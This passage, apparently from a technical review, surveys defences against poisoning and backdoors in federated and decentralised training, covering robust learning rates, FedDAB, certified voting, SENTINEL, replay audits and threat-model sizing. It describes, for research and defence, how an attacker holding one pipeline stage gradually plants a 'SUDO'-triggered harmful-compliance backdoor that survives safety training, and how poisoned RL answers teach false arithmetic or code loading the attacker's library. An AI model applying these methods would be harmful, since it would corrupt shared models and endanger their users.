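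### Checking whether updates agree

Malicious clients want to change the model in ways that honest clients don't, so some of their updates' entries should have different signs. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, turned this conjecture into a vote on each parameter. The server adds up the signs of the clients' values and sets the learning rate for parameter $j$ to

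$$\eta_j=\begin{cases}\eta & \text{if } \big|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta^k_j)\big|\ge\theta,\\ -\eta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose there are 40 clients, four of them malicious, and the threshold $\theta$ is 8. If 30 clients vote to raise a parameter and ten vote to lower it, the votes sum to 20, so the server takes a normal step. If the honest clients split 18 to 18 and all four attackers vote to raise the parameter, the sum is only 4, so the server reverses the step and lowers the parameter.

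In a test with these numbers on CIFAR-10, the robust learning rate cut attack success from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% measured without an attack. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.5%. Training was also slower, but the server could start without the defence and switch it on near the end to clean the model. The method's convergence theorem assumes that the server reverses any given parameter less than a quarter of the time. The theorem bounds the gradient of the loss but not the attack success rate.

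*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate method called FedDAB, which works in four steps.

1. Clients add a term to their training loss that keeps their model's internal representations close to the shared model's. This makes honest updates more alike.
2. The server measures how closely each update's direction matches the others.
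3. It takes the largest 30% of each update's entries and checks how many signs match the majority, counting the last three rounds as well as the current one.
4. It excludes any client whose score on either check is at least one standard deviation from the median, clips the remaining updates to their median length $c$, and averages them.

On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, the average attack success rate was 3.2% with FedDAB and 50.6% with the robust learning rate, across four attacks and malicious shares of 30%, 40% and 50%. The robust learning rate, a 2020 method, was originally tested mainly with 10% malicious clients. With AlignIns, an alignment check which predates FedDAB, the rate was 4.4%, so most of the improvement over the robust learning rate doesn't depend on FedDAB's additions. Those additions may matter more when clients' data is uneven. In a test on 100 classes of photos, as clients'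 data became less alike, attack success rose from 2–3% to 21–33% with the direction check alone but stayed at about 1% or below with the full method.

None of the four attacks was adapted to FedDAB. Fenaux and colleagues designed an attack on AlignIns that trains the most important entries honestly and hides the backdoor in the rest, but they didn't run it. A similar attack would be a good test for FedDAB, which also checks signs only on the largest entries.

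FedDAB's robustness theorem doesn't fill this gap. With $n$ clients and $f$ attackers, where $f<n/(3+\epsilon)$ for some positive $\epsilon$, it bounds the squared distance between the server's combined update and the honest average by

$$\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)\Big[\Big(\frac{2}{\epsilon}+1\Big)(2\bar\xi+L_2)+8c^2\Big],$$

where $\bar\xi$ measures noise in the honest gradients and $L_2$ measures heterogeneity. This limits the distance from the honest average, and a backdoor may need only a short distance.

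The bound is also loose. The server averages updates no longer than $c$, so the result is no longer than $c$ either. If the honest average is also no longer than $c$, the two are at most $2c$ apart, so their squared distance is at most $4c^2$. That is half of the $8c^2$ in the theorem, before counting the theorem's other terms. In this case, clipping alone gives a better guarantee than the theorem, without using the alignment checks.

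### Certifying one answer at a time

A vote among separately trained models can guarantee that a limited number of malicious clients won't change a particular answer. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) introduced the idea with randomly chosen groups of clients that could overlap. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a simpler version in which each client belongs to one group. The server assigns clients to groups by their user IDs, trains a separate model for each group and takes a majority vote.

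Suppose 100 phones form 20 groups of five, and each group trains its own model. On one photo, 13 models vote "car", four vote "bird" and three vote "ship". A malicious phone can corrupt only its own group's model. At worst, that model switches from "car" to "bird", which cuts the lead of "car" over "bird" from nine votes to seven.

| Corrupted models | Car | Bird | Answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 13 | 4 | Car |
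| 4 | 9 | 8 | Car |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | Bird |

Up to four malicious phones can't change this answer, whatever they send. In general, if attackers can corrupt at most $k$ models and the top answer leads by more than $2k$ votes, the answer can't change. FLCert's theorem gives the exact number of malicious clients an answer can withstand as

$$m^*=\left\lfloor\frac{n_y-n_z-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $n_y$ and $n_z$ are the votes for the top two answers, and $\tau$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

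The rule also works when the attackers may already be present. If at most $k$ of the models are corrupt and the winning answer leads by more than $2k$ votes in the server's count, honest training would have produced the same answer. The operator can therefore check each input as it arrives, including a photo with a letter F in the corner, without knowing the trigger.

A convergence guarantee concerns the average loss over honest clients' data, so it allows any output on a marked photo. The vote certificate covers the marked photo itself and needs no assumption about heterogeneity or the shape of the loss. But it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since a system that called every photo a car would satisfy it perfectly.

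The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a few clients. Cao and colleagues spread handwritten digits evenly over 1,000 clients and divided the clients into 500 groups. With 100 malicious clients, they could certify correct answers for 81% of test images. The figure was 74% when the data was less even. Plain averaging without attackers reached about 98% accuracy in the digit tests described earlier, although the set-ups differed.

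Dividing the clients into more groups lets the system tolerate more attackers but makes each model worse. Ten hospitals in five pairs could tolerate two malicious members if all five models agreed, but each model would learn from only two hospitals. The server also has to store every model and run all of them on each input. Clients needn't do more work in training, because each one helps train only one model, and small groups' models converge faster. The certificate holds only if the number of malicious accounts stays within a limit, so it fails if an attacker can register enough fake phones.

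Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, certify answers from a single trained model. In each round but the last, the server clips the shared model's parameters and adds random noise. At the end it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, which vote on each input. If the top answer has at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other answer has at most $p_B$, the attack can't have changed the answer as long as

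$$D\le -\log\!\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big),$$

where $D$ measures how much the attack changed the distribution of noisy models. With shares of 0.7 and 0.1, the limit is 0.32. A second theorem bounds $D$ using the number of attackers, how much they scale their updates, and the size of the change they make to their training examples. More noise makes $D$ smaller but also lowers accuracy.

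The guarantee rests on assumptions that an attacker needn't satisfy. The loss must be convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression. The guarantee also assumes that the attackers act together in one round and change their data by a limited amount. Cao and colleagues point out that a malicious client can change its data arbitrarily, so they give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero with one such client. In an experiment in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), adding enough noise to stop a stronger attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

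### Testing for backdoors

A clean test set can't show that a model has no backdoor. In the letter-F example, the clean and backdoored models give the same answer to every unmarked photo. Natural triggers are nearly as hard to find this way. If one photo in 100,000 shows a car in front of a striped wall, a random test set of 10,000 photos has about a 90% chance of containing none.

Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network contains a backdoor is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Searching a model may still find some kinds of trigger, such as small patches, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is clean.

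Evaluators should therefore plant their own backdoors in a simulation and measure what remains after the defence. The simulated attackers should know the defence and train against it. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 backdoor defences from across machine learning, found that researchers almost never test this way. In the reviewers' own tests of 15 representative defences, good results on simple datasets didn't carry over to harder ones. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for federated learning, also found hidden failures in leading defences against adaptive triggers.

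A test should include several types of trigger: a patch, a natural object such as sunglasses, a rare kind of input, and a trigger split among clients. For the split trigger, the evaluator should test each piece as well as the whole. Lian and colleagues found that in models trained on the pieces, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. They sampled 15 papers that used a split-trigger attack as a baseline, and none had tested the pieces separately.

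Comparisons between triggers also need to keep the number of attackers the same. Researchers had compared several attackers using pieces of a trigger with one attacker using the whole trigger, and had credited the stronger attacks to splitting the trigger. When Lian and colleagues separated the two effects, extra attackers raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, while splitting changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

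An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy from the same round. A ten-class model that guesses at random has an attack success rate of only 10%, but it is useless as a classifier. Measuring how many triggered images the model classifies correctly also helps. In one 100-class test, FedDAB held attack success to 0.7%, but the model classified only about 48% of triggered images correctly, compared with about 58% of clean ones.

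### When filters exclude honest clients

A client with rare data sends unusual updates, and most filters can't tell it from an attacker. Suppose ten of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of attackers but flags 5% of honest clients. It will flag about 59 clients, about 50 of them honest.

FedDAB's threshold is stricter. If nobody attacked and the scores followed a normal distribution, about a third of clients would fail each check. If the two scores were also independent, about half would fail at least one. Excluding clients at random would mostly waste data, but these checks would exclude clients with unusual data more often than others.

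Other defences have the same problem. In the robust learning rate example, suppose five honest clients with kangaroo photos send updates to raise a parameter and everyone else sends zero. The sum is 5, below the threshold of 8, so the server lowers the parameter and makes the model worse at recognising kangaroos. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) found that this defence reduced backdoor success but made the model less fair, especially when clients' data differed more. Voting can also suppress rare knowledge. If only one group of clients has kangaroo photos, the other 19 models will probably outvote that group's model.

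A filter can help an attacker by rejecting clients that hold correctly labelled examples of the rare inputs a backdoor targets, because those clients' updates may counteract the backdoor. Krum rejected such clients in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Being flagged can damage an organisation's reputation, lose it payments and exclude it from later projects, according to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025). The paper recommends weighing the harm of excluding an honest client against the risk of missing an attacker. In a federation of ten hospitals, the operator can ask a flagged hospital about its patients before excluding it. That isn't practical with phones, but the operator can compare the model's accuracy with and without the filter on a trusted test set that includes rare groups.

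## Defending language models trained on untrusted machines

A large language model may not fit on any one participant's machine, so groups that train such models over the internet on volunteers' or rented computers have to decide how to divide the work. That choice determines what an attacker can tamper with.

In *data parallelism*, every participant holds the whole model, trains it on different text and sends a complete update. This is close to federated averaging, so robust aggregation rules still apply. In *pipeline parallelism*, each participant holds only a few consecutive layers of the model, called a *stage*, and passes its results to the participant holding the next stage. In shared reinforcement learning, participants write answers to training questions and exchange them as text.

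### One batch through three stages

Suppose machines A, B and C each hold a third of a model's layers. They process a batch of text as follows.

1. A runs the text through the first layers and sends B the resulting lists of numbers, called activations.
2. B runs the activations through the middle layers and sends its own activations to C.
3. C runs the last layers, predicts the next words and computes the loss.
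4. C works out how to change its own layers. It also sends B an activation gradient, which shows how the loss would change if B's activations changed.
5. B uses this gradient to change its layers and sends a similar one to A, which changes the first layers.

If B sends zeros in step 2, C trains on meaningless input and sends meaningless values back, so all three stages train incorrectly. If B sends incorrect values only in step 5, C's layers still train correctly but A's don't.

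The server can't take a median of the three machines' updates, because each update changes different parameters. Larger systems run several copies of every stage and can combine the copies' updates with a robust rule. But an honest machine that receives corrupted activations computes a corrupted update. Suppose a model has 16 stages, a quarter of the machines at each stage are malicious, and the system routes batches at random. If all the attackers act at once, only about 1% of batches ($0.75^{16}$) avoid every malicious machine, so nearly all the updates are corrupt.

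### Checking what passes between stages

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages to catch bad signals before they spread. Each verifier keeps a running average, calculated as in worker momentum, of the activations that the copies of a stage send over roughly the last ten steps. It keeps a similar average for activation gradients. The verifier compares each new message with the corresponding average in four ways, including the share of entries whose sign differs. It flags a machine whose deviation is far outside the usual range, and bans it after five violations or a single extreme one.

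A verifier that flags a machine also notifies the verifiers further along, so that they don't flag honest machines that received corrupted input. Affected machines receive the running average of past gradients instead of real ones, so training can continue.

The main tests used a model with 600 million parameters on 128 machines, eight for each of 16 stages. A quarter of the machines were malicious, but only a quarter of the malicious ones attacked at any one time. The table shows the loss on held-out text after 5,000 steps.

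| Attack | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.821 | 3.819 |
| Send zeros as activations | 11.761 | 3.809 |
| Replace activations with noise inside the normal range | 7.682 | 3.826 |
| Send activation gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.157 | 3.826 |
| Flip 1% of the signs in activation gradients | 3.982 | 3.990 |

SENTINEL never detected the last attack. Across more than 75 attack setups, it detected the most harmful attacks more reliably than the weak ones, but weak attacks can still do harm. A loss 0.17 higher means the model typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of one) about 16% less probability.

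SENTINEL helps training keep progressing and converge. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that training still reaches a neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero, with the neighbourhood's size proportional to the detection threshold. Like the error floor of a robust aggregation rule, this guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor, and the team lists backdoors as a separate threat that SENTINEL doesn't address.

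The guarantee requires an honest majority in every stage, which is harder to achieve than an honest majority overall. If 32 of 128 machines were malicious and the operator assigned machines to 16 stages at random, at least one stage would lack an honest majority more than 80% of the time. The experiments avoided this by putting the same proportion of attackers in each stage. Larger stages make an honest majority in every stage more likely. With 100 machines per stage, the paper's formula gives a 95% chance of this if attackers make up at most about 33% of machines.

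The operator must also run the first and last stages and train with only honest machines until the averages settle, which took 1,000 steps in these tests. At the cloud prices in the paper, a verifier costs only about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains one stage of a four-billion-parameter model.

SENTINEL's detection was less accurate in some of the larger tests. When 176 machines trained a model with four billion parameters, it caught 69% of attackers, and the final loss was 3.714, compared with 3.668 without an attack. In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, most of the machines it flagged during one attack were honest.

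### A backdoor from a single stage

An attacker who holds one stage never sees the training text or the model's answers unless that stage is the first or last. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that such an attacker can still plant a backdoor. They split a one-billion-parameter chat model into four stages and gave the attacker the second. While the group fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance, the attacker tried to make it comply with harmful requests that ended in the word "SUDO".

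Before the group starts training, the attacker downloads the same base model and trains a private copy to comply when the trigger is present and behave properly otherwise. This training changes only the second stage's layers. The backdoor is contained in the difference between that stage's parameters before training, $S_{\text{base}}$, and after, $S_{\text{bad}}$.

During the group's training, the attacker behaves normally except at every 25th step, when it adds a tenth of that difference to its stage:

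$$S \leftarrow S + 0.1\,(S_{\text{bad}} - S_{\text{base}}).$$

After ten such steps it has added the whole difference. The trigger cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 80% to 6%, while the loss on finance conversations barely changed.

The group might follow this with safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The attack still succeeded on more than 60% of harmful requests after such training. When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start, safety training erased the backdoor.

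The attacker needs the base model, which participants in open training normally have. It also needs to know which layers belong to its stage, or else prepare a separate change for each possible stage. The evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and one trigger, and Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence other than safety training. Only one participant held each stage in their tests. Extra copies of a stage might help, because the attacker would have to get the change into those copies too.

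SENTINEL would probably defend poorly against this attack. It compares messages during ordinary training, when the trigger doesn't need to be present, and the attacker trained the altered stage to behave normally without it.

### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding good answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, often 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then raises or lowers the probability of every token in answer $i$ according to its *advantage*,

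$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) exploited the fact that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Their attacker submits correct answers with something harmful in the reasoning. Suppose three of the 12 answers in a group come from the attacker, and the nine honest ones are all wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each malicious answer has an advantage of 1.73. The honest models then learn the harmful part along with the correct solution.

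The main tests used models with 1.5 billion parameters, and one of the four participants was malicious. The attackers had access to worked solutions to the training questions. The team tried two defences against four attacks.

| What the attacker taught | Effect without a defence | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in the reasoning | In almost 100% of answers after 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
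| That 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Stopped it only after about 50 rounds |
| Code that loads the attacker's software library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The probability check accepts an answer only if every token was among the 50 that the shared model considered most likely at that point. It rejects an out-of-place phrase but accepts "5" as the answer to "2 + 2 =", probably because the model gives "5" some probability there. The check also requires every participant to have the same model.

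The judge is a separate language model that reads each answer and rejects any that is wrong or contains anything malicious. A judge with 14 billion parameters accepted fewer than 4% of the answers from the phrase and arithmetic attacks, but it also rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions. A larger judge isn't necessarily better, since one with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of the answers containing the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who write their answers to fool the judge.

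Both defences are meant to keep the model's outputs correct. The last attack is a denial of service, because it teaches the model to give long answers, which make the finished model slower and more expensive to run. The attacker asks the shared model each question 80 times and submits the longest of the answers that earn the highest reward. These answers are correct and come from the shared model itself, so there is no reason for either defence to reject them.

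A token limit addresses this attack, but it has to suit the task. The experiments already limited sequences to 1,024 tokens, and answers still more than doubled in length. A tighter limit will also cut off some honest answers to hard questions. Token limits protect the operator's budget but do nothing about false arithmetic or malicious code.

### Redoing some of the work

In open training of language models, the project often supplies the data, so an auditor can repeat part of the work and compare the results. A federated learning server can't do this because it doesn't have its clients' data. Auditing this way doesn't require most participants to be honest, and it doesn't flag unusual data as an attack.

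An auditor can't check a whole run by training a second model from scratch. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs from different random starting points end with different parameters, and both are valid. Rerunning a few steps from a recorded starting state with recorded data does give the same result, apart from small rounding differences.

The participant therefore has to commit to its records before it knows which steps the auditor will check. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each step, so it can't alter the records afterwards. The auditor then picks steps at random, loads the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the training from there. If $k$ of $N$ steps are bad and the auditor checks $s$, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

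$$1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}.$$

According to *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), an auditor who checks ten steps in a run of 200 has a 5% chance of picking a bad step if there is only one, and a 41% chance if there are ten.

The single-stage backdoor needed ten steps that honest training could not have produced. An auditor would have to check 51 steps of a 200-step run, about a quarter of the total, to have a 95% chance of checking at least one of them. Adding the whole backdoor in one step would make it much harder to find by spot checks, but in the experiment safety training removed that version. Spot checks and safety training might therefore work well together, although nobody has tested the combination against this attack.

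Each check can require the auditor to repeat several steps, because the nearest checkpoint may be some way back. Xia and colleagues tried to reduce this work by checking more of the steps where the loss or the size of the update looked unusual. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this shortened the audit by 49% and 67% in two cases where the attacker had changed the learning rate. It lengthened the audit by 38% when the attacker had skipped updates in ways that looked normal. The team used its knowledge of which steps were bad to decide how many to check, which a real auditor couldn't do.

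Rounding makes it difficult to compare machines' results exactly. In the common 32-bit number format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent the next whole number. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding 2 gives 16,777,218. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two honest machines can get different results.

Auditors can deal with small differences between machines' results in two ways. The first is to accept differences up to a limit set from experiments, as *OVIG* (2026) describes, but an attacker might then hide small changes below the limit. The second is to make every machine calculate in the same order. *Verde* (2025) reports that this slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30%. It proposes giving the same job to several machines and resolving any disagreement, which at least doubles the total work.

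Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, used exact arithmetic of this kind to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any single training step on an ordinary processor or graphics card and get exactly the published result. Repeating the whole run on one such machine isn't feasible, so the team plans for many volunteers to check different steps until every step is covered. They want full coverage because a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and random checks could miss them.

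*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system with lower overhead. It records a compact fingerprint of the model at every step and repeats only occasional steps. On a model with two billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version works only if the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the trainer's own machine.

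Repeating training steps shows whether a participant did the agreed calculation, which supports both convergence and correct outputs, but it can't show that the agreed data was harmless. If someone adds poisoned examples to the data before training, every step will still pass the check, and Xia and colleagues exclude this case.

Spot checks are also less suited to keeping a run going, because some attacks wreck a model within a few steps, before a random check is likely to find them. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that repeating every step as it happens would catch every attack in their setting but halve the training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens a second.

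### What operators of public runs have reported

Prime Intellect and Templar, two projects that train models on strangers' machines, have published reports on their runs. Templar describes participants who cheated, apparently for rewards, but none of the three reports discussed here documents deliberate sabotage or a backdoor.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prime Intellect let outside participants only generate answers for the reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model, while the company's trusted machines did the training. Participants sent a fingerprint of the model's internal activations with their answers, and producing these fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. Checking a fingerprint could be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, and the company checked only a random sample. Participants who failed a check lost their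 stake and were removed from the run.

The system also chose each participant's questions, which would hinder the 2 + 2 = 5 attack because the attacker needs to pick suitable ones. The run's designers saw training become unstable, but attributed this to the training method and a probable software fault.

Templar let strangers contribute full updates to a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 70 participants over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. The system accepted at most 20 updates in a round, so it had to turn some honest ones away, and the difference between the two averages is therefore not a measure of bad behaviour.

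A validator scored updates by how much they reduced the loss on small samples of text, and the system scaled them so that no unusually large update could dominate. These checks help training converge, but a backdoored update that also reduced the loss on ordinary text could pass them. Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter Consilience run was less exposed to strangers, since Lidin and colleagues list it as open only to approved participants.

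The documented cheating happened in a smaller Templar project that rewarded participants for writing answers for reinforcement learning. Templar Research's *grail-v0* required participants to prove that the correct model had processed their answers. The proof was a set of 16 fingerprints, and a cheater had at most about a 1 in 600 chance of guessing each one.

Participants bypassed the proof without forging it. Some wrote their answers with a smaller model, then ran the finished text through the correct one to get valid fingerprints. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to reveal the solution. The model then no longer had to reason its way to the solution, and its answers became much shorter.

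Templar Research responded by adding a second check, which measures how likely the correct model would have been to choose each token. This check sometimes flags honest participants, so the system bans a participant only when a large share of its sampled answers fail. The trainer uses new answers before the validators have finished checking them, so bad ones can affect training for one window of about six minutes. The operators report that this didn't destabilise training in their experiments.

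## Judging how much defence a deployment needs

An aggregation rule's guarantee holds for at most $f$ Byzantine clients per round, but an operator usually starts with a guess about the whole population, such as "at most one client in ten is compromised". If the server samples clients at random, the number of attackers varies from round to round, so $f$ has to be large enough for rounds that include unusually many of them.

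### From the population to a single round

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are compromised and the server samples 10 clients per round. The chance of drawing exactly $k$ attackers is

$$\Pr(X=k)=\frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{90}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}}.$$

| $f$ | Chance that a round exceeds it | Expected number in 1,000 rounds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 26% | 262 |
| 2 | 6.0% | 60 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 4 | 0.07% | 0.7 |

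Each round has one attacker on average, but a quarter of rounds will have more than the one that $f=1$ allows for. A rule built for $f=2$ lacks its guarantee in roughly 60 of 1,000 rounds. The highest possible setting is $f=4$, because five attackers would be half the sample. Even then, there is about a 49% chance that at least one of 1,000 rounds has more than four attackers.

The damage in such a round depends on the aggregation rule. In the earlier ten-client example, suppose a third attacker sending −100 replaces the honest client that sent 1.3. The trimmed mean with $f=2$ removes only two of the three malicious values and returns −15.9, while the median returns 0.85. If updates are first clipped to a maximum length of 1.5, the trimmed mean returns 0.48. An operator who is unsure of $f$ should therefore use the median or clip updates before trimming.

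Larger samples make $f$ easier to choose. The next table gives the smallest $f$ that holds in all 1,000 rounds with at least 99% probability. Its last column lists $f/(m-2f)$, where $m$ is the sample size. As explained earlier, no rule can guarantee a squared error below this multiple of the honest variance.

| Clients sampled | Smallest safe $f$ | Share of the sample | Best possible guarantee |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
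| 10 | None | | |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.75 |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.13 |

Ten attackers among 100 clients are much harder to tolerate when the server samples 20 clients per round than when it uses all 100. Sampling is rarely a problem for deployments on phones. If one phone in a thousand is malicious and the server samples 1,000 per round, tolerating $f=8$ malicious clients per round, less than 1% of the sample, is enough for 1,000 rounds.

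### What theory says about the sample size

Most convergence proofs assume that every client takes part in every round. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proved a guarantee for robust aggregation with random sampling and several local training steps. If $b$ of $n$ clients are Byzantine and training lasts $T$ rounds, the number of attackers stays at or below $f$ in every round with probability at least $p$ when

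$$m \ge \frac{1}{D(f/m,\,b/n)}\,\ln\frac{T}{1-p}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

$D$ measures how far the tolerated share is from the true share. The larger this gap, the smaller the sample can be, though sampling every client also works.

Allouah and colleagues find the smallest usable sample by setting the tolerated share to one half and adding a small margin. With 10% Byzantine clients, 500 rounds and 99% confidence, this gives 26 clients per round. They used this size in a test with 150 clients and set $f$ to 11. The guarantee is weak because the rule had to tolerate 11 Byzantine clients of the 26 sampled, or 42%, when only 10% of the federation was Byzantine.

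They also derived a second, larger sample size, which is 369 clients for the same numbers. Sampling more clients than this can lower the error floor only by a constant factor. With 369 clients, the condition allows $f=67$, or 18% of the sample.

The theorem's error floor is

$$165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+6G^2\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of local steps, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each gradient, $G^2$ limits heterogeneity, and $\kappa$ is the rule's coefficient for the sampled clients. More local steps average out the noise, provided each step is small enough. In tests, raising $K$ from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. The constant 165 is too large for the formula to predict the error of a real system, but it does show which changes help.

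### The argument that production systems face little danger

In 2022, *Back to the Drawing Board* argued that researchers had been testing attackers much stronger than any real system would face. Some attacks assumed control of 25% of clients. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that is 250 million phones, which would cost over $6 billion at the paper's estimate of $25 per device. Anyone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider who could reach so many phones through the app could probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

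The study therefore tested much smaller shares, 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. These shares came from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of real attacks. In the handwriting test, 34,000 simulated clients trained a model over 500 rounds, with 50 taking part in each round. The table shows the accuracy that the paper's introduction gives for plain averaging.

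| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The handwriting figures conflict with the paper's results section, which gives a baseline of 82.3% and drops of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 points from model poisoning. So it is unclear which attack did more harm.

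The paper concludes that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but its evidence for this is weak. Two of its model-poisoning results are falls of nine or ten points, and it warns that a fall of three to seven points could help a competitor. It also reports the best accuracy reached in any round, so an operator who releases the last model, instead of testing every checkpoint and keeping the best, could do much worse. The paper's attacker multiplies a malicious update by as much as $10^{20}$, which ruins an averaged model as soon as the server samples that client. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, this would happen in about one round in 200, so about 92% of 500-round runs would include at least one ruined round.

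The evidence for norm bounding is better. With up to 1% of clients compromised, norm bounding, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean each lost less than one point of accuracy in most settings. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% compromised, norm bounding lost less than five points and the other two lost nothing. Norm bounding also needs about as much computation as plain averaging, and far less than MultiKrum. It is a reasonable defence against availability attacks for a phone system that can keep attackers this rare. *Back to the Drawing Board* also recommends limiting how many examples each client can train on, which weakens data poisoning and has almost no drawbacks.

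In the cross-silo tests mentioned earlier, data poisoning had no impact, whether the users who supplied the poisoned records were spread across the 50 institutions or concentrated in a few. But the study didn't test backdoors or institutions that tamper with their own updates, so its results don't show that a system is safe from either.

### Testing attacks under realistic conditions

Chen and colleagues built a testing library called TFLlib to measure how much of the danger in published attacks comes from generous assumptions. They simulated 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, and sampled ten per round. They changed the usual set-up in four ways:

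- Attackers take part only when the server happens to sample them.
- They can see one another's updates but not those of honest clients.
- They can't scale up their updates.
- Clients differ in their data, computing speed and connections, so some updates never arrive.

The first change greatly affects attacks that need several malicious clients in each round. An attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 clients to have at least four among the ten sampled in 99% of rounds. Chen and colleagues also calculate a 0.001% chance that an attack lasts five rounds in a row. That is the chance that one particular client is sampled in all five rounds. With ten malicious clients, the chance that at least one takes part in each of five given rounds is about 13%.

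TFLlib averages its measures over the last 10% of rounds. If $a_t$ is the attack success rate in round $t$ and $m$ is now the number of rounds in that final tenth, its two main measures for backdoors are

$$\mathrm{BSA}=\frac1m\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}a_t,\qquad \mathrm{BSV}=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}(a_t-\mathrm{BSA})^2}.$$

BSA is the average success rate, and BSV is how much that rate fluctuates. TFLlib measures ordinary accuracy the same way. For availability attacks, it averages the gap in accuracy between the attacked model and one trained without attackers.

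The paper defines these measures and includes availability attacks in the library, but it omits the results because they are incomplete. It gives no evidence on whether realistic conditions weaken these attacks.

Under the usual generous assumptions, several backdoor attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. Under realistic conditions, the results depended on the attack and the data. On hospital records, an attack using rare inputs stayed effective while three others did much worse. On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among clients reached a high success rate with one share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, so an operator would have noticed. Several attacks still worked well on photos and text. Model replacement did poorly on both sets of records, but it normally depends on scaling up the malicious update, which the test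 didn't allow.

An average can also make an unstable backdoor look less dangerous than it is. If the success rate alternates between 90% and 0% from round to round, BSA is 45%. But an operator who releases the model from a randomly chosen round has an even chance of releasing one whose backdoor works 90% of the time. Evaluators should report the share of rounds in which the backdoor works, as well as the average.

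All these tests used plain averaging without a robust defence. Chen and colleagues chose this setup because most platforms in their survey rely on simple aggregation. The results therefore indicate the risk to an unprotected system and can't show which defence to choose.

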